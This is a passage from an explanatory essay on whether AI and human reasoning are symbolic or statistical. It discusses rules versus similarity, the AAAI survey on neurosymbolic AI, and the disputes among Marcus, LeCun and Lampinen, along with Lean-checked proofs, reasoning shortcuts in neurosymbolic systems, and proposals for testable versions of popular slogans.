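Quilty-Dunn and colleagues attributed such failures to other parts of the mind, arguing that errors in adult reasoning mostly come from how people form and store beliefs rather than from the symbols in which they store them. They also pointed out that long after learning to say "not", three-year-olds still choose at random in some versions of the three-cup task, so learning the word can't be the whole explanation. In an easier test with transparent gumball machines, about 90% of three-year-olds' choices were for the machine certain to produce the right gumball.

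This is the distinction between competence and performance again, with the same risk of excusing any failure. *Neither Neural Networks nor the Language of Thought Alone Make a Complete Game* (Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives a more specific reason to expect messy behaviour. Someone who hears that Alice beat Bart at tug-of-war will probably infer that Alice is stronger and that neither of them is a platypus. These conclusions depend on what the listener thinks is likely and don't follow logically from the sentence. If a language of thought is always part of a larger system that deals in probabilities, its sharp distinctions will rarely show in behaviour. That weakens Lupyan's evidence against the hypothesis, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to test by behaviour alone.

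### Rules versus similarity

Psychologists had already run into the same difficulty in studying how people categorize things. According to one theory, people apply rules, such as "a square has four equal sides and four right angles", while according to another, they compare a new item with examples they remember. Experiments could decide between the theories only if researchers agreed on what counted as a rule.

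Ulrike Hahn and Nick Chater argued in 1998 that applying a rule and judging similarity both involve matching a new item against something in memory, but suggested that they differ in two ways. A rule needs an exact match, whereas similarity is a matter of degree. A rule is also more abstract than the items it applies to, whereas a remembered example is about as detailed as the new item. These differences separate the extreme cases well, but one can occur without the other. An average of all the dogs someone has seen is abstract, yet a new animal can match it to varying degrees.

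In an experiment that Lupyan describes, participants had to sort scenes by who was acting and who was being acted on. About 40% never worked out the principle. The rest could apply it to new scenes, but more readily when these resembled the scenes they had practised on, so they were doing something between following a general rule and relying on similarity.

In 2005 Emmanuel Pothos proposed treating rules as a special case of similarity in which only a few features matter. Suppose a remembered spam message contains "$", "!!", a link and a word in capitals. We can score a new message by

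similarity = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + w₄m₄

where each m is 1 if the new message shares that feature and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights w add up to 1. With four equal weights, a message that shares three of the features scores 0.75. If "$" has all the weight, the score is 1 for messages with a "$" and 0 for all others, which is the same as a rule. If "$" has a weight of 0.7 and the other features have 0.1 each, one could call the process either a sloppy rule or a lopsided comparison. A psychologist can estimate the weights from people's judgments without choosing between the two descriptions.

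## What becomes of debates that pit symbolic against statistical AI?

A psychologist who has measured the weights doesn't have to decide whether people use rules or similarity. People who argue about the future of AI rarely have such measurements, so their arguments depend heavily on what each of them means by "symbolic" and "neural".

### Half symbolic

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, two-thirds of whom worked in academia, for its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. One question asked for the "minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning". Of those who answered, 61.8% put the minimum at 50% or more, including 24.8% who put it at 75% or more, and the other 38.2% put it at 25% or below. Only slightly over half of the respondents took the questions on reasoning, so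 these figures come from about 260 people who had chosen the topic.

It is unclear what the percentages are percentages of. Suppose a language model spends an hour writing a proof and a symbolic program checks it in one second. The symbolic program takes up less than 0.03% of the running time, but every proof has to pass its check. Two researchers who expect this same system to reach human-level reasoning could answer 1% and 100%.

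The respondents also defined reasoning loosely. Only 23.7% thought that a process must use a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning, and 37.4% thought that its results must be guaranteed correct. Most of those who wanted at least half of the techniques to be symbolic must therefore have meant something other than formal solvers, or thought that solvers are useful for reasoning but not part of it.

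Journalists mostly quoted two other results. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it. These opinions differ, since someone could doubt scaling but expect a new kind of neural network to succeed. It is also unclear whether a language model that writes and runs Python programs counts as neural networks "alone". AAAI published the results in March 2025, before any language model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

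### Marcus, Sutton, LeCun and Kaelbling

Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) uses the survey to introduce a dispute among well-known researchers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the best-known advocate of combining the traditions. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus says AI needs three things from the symbolic tradition: operations on variables, as in y = 3x + 2; structured representations that distinguish "horse rides astronaut" from "astronaut rides horse"; and something like a database, to keep facts about an individual apart from facts about its kind.

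Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods based on search and learning keep beating systems into which people build their own insights. Sutton told *Nature* that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". But symbolic systems aren't always manually crafted. ID3 learned its weather rules from examples, and search, which Sutton recommends, is a classic symbolic technique. The lesson is about who supplies the knowledge, so it counts against Cyc, a project begun in 1984 that now has more than 25 million axioms of common sense, such as "people love their children", but not against a language model that writes its own programs.

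Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Browning and LeCun explain why in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, so a small change in a weight has to produce a small change in the output. Rules for discrete symbols, such as the rule for adding 3 + 5, don't allow this kind of gradual adjustment.

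Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, answer that the symbolic part doesn't need a slope. Suppose a network is learning to read handwritten digits, and the only thing it is told about two images is that the digits add up to 8. It gives the first image a probability of 0.6 of being a 3 and 0.4 of being a 5, and the second a probability of 0.7 of being a 5 and 0.3 of being a 3. The probability of a total of 8 is

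0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

If the first image's probabilities change to 0.7 and 0.3, the total becomes 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The training program can therefore work out which way to shift the weights, even though the rule for adding digits is still rigid. Other methods treat a solver as a black box and estimate the direction by calling it several times. LeCun's objection may still apply to particular designs, but it is wrong as a general claim of incompatibility.

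Browning and LeCun's main question is better: must people build symbol manipulation into a machine, or can the machine learn it? They thought a machine could learn it. The variables that researchers later found in Llama's attention heads are good evidence for this, at least if approximate symbols count. They dismissed as "semantics" the question of whether the code that runs a neural network makes it a hybrid.

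The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling considers the argument a distraction: "I'm a magpie. I'll do anything that makes my robots better." Kaelbling uses symbols where they help, but thinks Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics was almost surely a bad idea, because everyday rules have so many exceptions. Jiayuan Mao, a former student of Kaelbling's, built a system in which a neural network recognizes objects and a symbolic program answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao says that a neural network alone needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy at this, whereas the combined system needs a tenth as many to reach the same accuracy, and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many.

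### Mathematics with and without Lean

Mathematics looks like the best place to settle the dispute, because it consists of symbols and rules and has clear standards of success. It also has Lean, a programming language in which people or machines can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a program to check every step.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, working in Lean, reached silver-medal level on olympiad problems. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and a language model guided a tree search for proofs. A year later, a DeepMind system that reasoned entirely in ordinary language reached gold-medal level. Lampinen's *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* takes this as a sign that removing the strict symbolic structure helped. The later result shows that a system can reach gold-medal level without Lean, but the competition problems were different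 and language models had improved a great deal since 2024. To find out what difference Lean makes, researchers would have to give one model the same problems with and without it.

In 2026 language models began to settle open problems, including the Jacobian Conjecture. A general-purpose model disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, which had been open for about 80 years. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls this "truly, genuinely amazing", but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and that Claude could not have done it alone.

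Within days, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of another old conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column covered them as "dual proofs". The conjecture implies that one particular function of a table of numbers takes an infeasible number of additions and multiplications to compute. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), both proofs come with versions for Lean. Vladimir Gubailovsky's *How Machines Learned to Prove Theorems and Changed Mathematics Forever* (2026, in Russian) says mathematicians now trust Lean to judge whether proofs are correct, including for the Riemann hypothesis.

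So a history of AI mathematics can emphasize either the neural networks that find the proofs or the symbolic program that checks them.

### Who gets the credit?

Marcus argued in 2025 that AI companies had vindicated the neurosymbolic approach, without admitting it, by giving their models symbolic tools. One of his examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight discs take at least 255. As Marcus recounts in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Apple researchers found in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that language models that had to write out the moves themselves could solve small versions but broke down completely on larger ones. Another group found that models like OpenAI's o3 did much better when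 they could write and run a program.

The program can be very short. It moves a stack by moving everything except the largest disc to the spare peg, moving the largest disc, and then moving the rest on top of it. The first and last steps are smaller versions of the same problem, so the program can call itself. The language model contributes this idea, and the Python interpreter carries out the 255 moves without error.

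Lampinen accepts that tools help, and points out that connectionists predicted in 1986 that they would. The connectionists argued that neither people nor neural networks are naturally good at formal logic, so both benefit from writing symbols down and working through a problem in simple steps. With practice, both can learn to do some of this internally, though never perfectly. Lampinen doesn't count such tools as part of the intelligence, so on this view a language model that uses Lean supports symbolic theories of the mind no more than a mathematician who uses an algebra program does.

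Much of this disagreement is about words. Marcus considers the system a hybrid because he counts the interpreter as part of it, while Lampinen considers it a neural network that uses the interpreter as a tool. No experiment could show which boundary is correct. They also mean different things by success, so both of their claims could be true. Marcus's claim is mainly about engineering, that models with symbolic tools outperform models without them. Lampinen's is about cognition, that the reasoning is not driven by a classical symbol system.

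Some of the disagreement is factual. Marcus thinks that human thought depends on operations over variables, which even infants can perform, while Lampinen thinks that people learn classical symbol manipulation late and with effort. Lampinen's evidence includes an early experiment in which people worked through examples from group theory, a branch of algebra, and then did little better than chance on questions about the general rules. Mathematicians make mistakes too, and the Jacobian Conjecture was notorious for its flawed proofs. This is evidence that formal reasoning is difficult, but it doesn't show that people think without variables. They could use variables in thought and still be bad at group theory, just as they can know a language's grammar and still get lost in a nested sentence.

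Another factual question is how much the recent results in mathematics depended on symbolic tools. Lampinen says that the models probably wrote equations or programs while working on the two disproofs and may have used symbolic software to check their results. Lampinen reasonably considers this irrelevant to the question about cognition, but an engineer would want to know how much the tools contributed.

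Marcus also writes that companies are building in tool use rather than having models learn it, which is only half right. People wrote the Python interpreter, but a model learns from data what code to write and presumably, to a large extent, when to use the interpreter.

### Why every language model can count as neurosymbolic

Marcus supports his claim that o3 with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic by quoting the AI researcher François Chollet, who also calls AlphaGo neurosymbolic and adds that "these are universally accepted definitions". But there are several definitions, and they give conflicting results for ordinary cases.

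The computer scientist Henry Kautz, who also served on the AAAI panel, gave the best-known classification in his 2020 lecture *The Third AI Summer*. It sorts systems into six types by how their neural and symbolic parts fit together. Some of the examples below are newer than the lecture.

| Type | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symbols go into a neural network and symbols come out | Any language model |
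| 2 | A symbolic program calls a neural network | AlphaGo, whose tree search uses a network to pick out promising moves |
| 3 | A neural network turns raw input into symbols for a separate reasoner | Mao's system for questions about objects |
| 4 | Symbolic rules supply what the network learns from | Lake and Baroni's network, trained on invented grammars |
| 5 | Logical statements are turned into parts of the network | Logic tensor networks, in which statements can be partly true |
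| 6 | A neural network calls a symbolic reasoner as it works | A language model that runs Python programs |

Type 1, the loosest, requires only that the network's input and output consist of symbols. Every language model belongs to it, including GPT-2, which Marcus calls a "pure" language model with no direct use of symbols. If type 1 counts as neurosymbolic, the claim that neurosymbolic systems outperform language models is meaningless, because it compares a category with some of its own members.

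*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires a system to learn from data and to reason logically using "a predefined set of symbols and rules". GPT-2 doesn't meet it because nobody gave it any rules. A language model with a Python interpreter may meet it, since Python's rules are predefined, but running a program to draw a picture is hardly logical reasoning. A third definition is De Smet and De Raedt's formula, which combines a logic function with a belief function.

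Kautz's types are still useful when people name them individually. Someone could test the claim that type 2 beats type 6 at Go, for example. But counting AlphaGo and o3 as two wins for one approach hides how their designs are nearly opposite. AlphaGo's main program is a symbolic search that calls a neural network, while o3 is a neural network that calls a symbolic program.

### A guarantee about the wrong thing

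Many people recommend symbolic AI because they expect it to be transparent and reliable, and it does have an advantage here. A reward or penalty during training only makes a network more likely to behave in a certain way. Marra and colleagues contrast this with a "shield", a separate layer that blocks any action that breaks a formal rule. A shield can guarantee that a car never drives on when the symbol "pedestrian" is true.

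But the guarantee depends on the symbols being correct. Marra and colleagues give an example from a 2023 paper by Emanuele Marconato and others. A driving system has a neural network that takes in a view of the road and outputs two symbols, "red light" and "pedestrian", and a rule that stops the car if either is true. The network is trained only on whether the car should have stopped, so it can get every case right by classifying pedestrians as red lights. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

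The mistake has no effect until someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians:

| On the road | Symbol reported | Car | Ambulance should | Ambulance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | Red light | Stops | Go | Goes |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stops | Stop | Goes |
| Neither | None | Goes | Go | Goes |

An engineer could correctly prove that the ambulance always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but it would still drive into people if "pedestrian" were false when they were in its path.

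Marra and colleagues also describe a version of the handwritten-digit task in which each example has three images and the network is trained only on the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. A network can satisfy this rule by reading every image as a 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. Supplying the totals largely solves the problem, because two images that add up to 0 must both be zeros, an image that adds up to 1 with a zero must be a one, and so on up to nine. Whether a rule gives its symbols the right meaning therefore depends on what else the network learns from. The most direct remedy is to have people label the intermediate symbols too, but one of the approach's attractions was that it needed fewer labels.

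Programs without a neural network avoid reasoning shortcuts mainly by leaving the interpretation to people. MYCIN relied on a doctor to say whether an organism was Gram-negative. Lean relies on someone to translate the conjecture correctly, and that person can make subtle mistakes. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A translator who forgets this can turn a hard conjecture into a different, easy statement, and Lean will accept a valid proof of that statement instead.

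Being symbolic doesn't make a system easy to understand either. Marra and colleagues consider neurosymbolic models interpretable when the reasoning is limited in complexity and the symbols mean what people think they mean. Even then, the explanation covers only part of the system. It can show that a car stopped because "pedestrian" was true, but not why the network classified something as a pedestrian. The reasoning can also be very complex. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 250,000 pages long, and reading it at a page a minute, day and night, would take almost six months. Gubailovsky cites a warning from *Nature* that people can now check a proof faster than they can understand it.

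Exact guarantees can also require too much computation. The "happy implies coffee or publication" calculation had eight rows for three statements, and 40 statements would need about a trillion rows. Marra and colleagues reject the conclusion that symbolic methods can't scale, because many problems have shortcuts and an approximate method can sometimes guarantee that the answer lies within a certain range.

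Neural networks can have guarantees as well. AAAI mentions using formal reasoning to check that slightly altering an input can't change a network's answer. This applies a symbolic method to a network that is as statistical as any other.

### Three slogans as testable claims

Mao's claim about training examples is a good example of how to argue in these debates. It specifies a component (a symbolic program that reasons about objects), a task (questions about how objects are arranged) and a comparison (a neural network alone, at the same accuracy), so other researchers could disprove it if it were wrong. Popular slogans usually leave out at least one of the three.

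**"Scaling is not enough."** The slogan doesn't specify what developers would scale or what it would not be enough for. Marcus meant more training data and computing power, while others include the time a model spends on each answer. AGI is a poor choice of goal because, as The Decoder notes, researchers have no agreed test for it. The Prolog problems on which GPT-5.5 scored 67% at a depth of 20 would be better. A testable version is:

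*On logic problems 20 steps deep, written in ordinary English, a model trained with ten times as much computing power but no tools will make more mistakes than the original model with a Prolog interpreter.*

It matters that the problems are in English, because if they were already in Prolog, the interpreter would solve them by itself and the test would be trivial. The smaller model has to translate them, which can go badly wrong. Scientific American describes a 2023 test in which GPT-3 translated a question about touching a blue object into Cyc's logical language. The translation looked right at first, but it implied that the date was touching the object.

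**"Tool use vindicates neurosymbolic AI."** Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, come close to a test. Their best agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A much simpler agent, in which a language model writes a proof, Lean checks it and the model tries again, solved the same nine Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. Both agents used Lean, so the comparison shows how much the rest of the design matters but not how much Lean does. The missing comparison would test this claim:

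*With the same model and the same budget, feedback from Lean leads to more correct proofs than feedback from a second copy of the model.*

Lean could still check the final proofs from both groups, as long as the second group's model didn't see Lean's verdicts while working. A tie would suggest that having a critic helps, whether or not the critic is symbolic. Nine successes are too few for a reliable comparison, so the test should include the number sequences. Marcus and Lampinen could agree in advance on what the result would mean for engineering, even if they still disagreed about what to call the winning system.

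**"Symbolic AI is more trustworthy."** The ambulance provides a test, preferably in a simulator:

*After training on the same ordinary driving, a system with explicit symbols and an edited rule will hit fewer pedestrians as an ambulance than a plain neural network retrained on 1,000 examples of ambulance driving.*

Changing one rule is much quicker than collecting examples, and the change should work immediately if the symbols are right. But if the network has learned to report pedestrians as red lights, the symbolic system will do far worse than the plain network. Researchers should therefore run the test twice, once with a network that learned only when to stop and once with one that also learned from labelled pedestrians.
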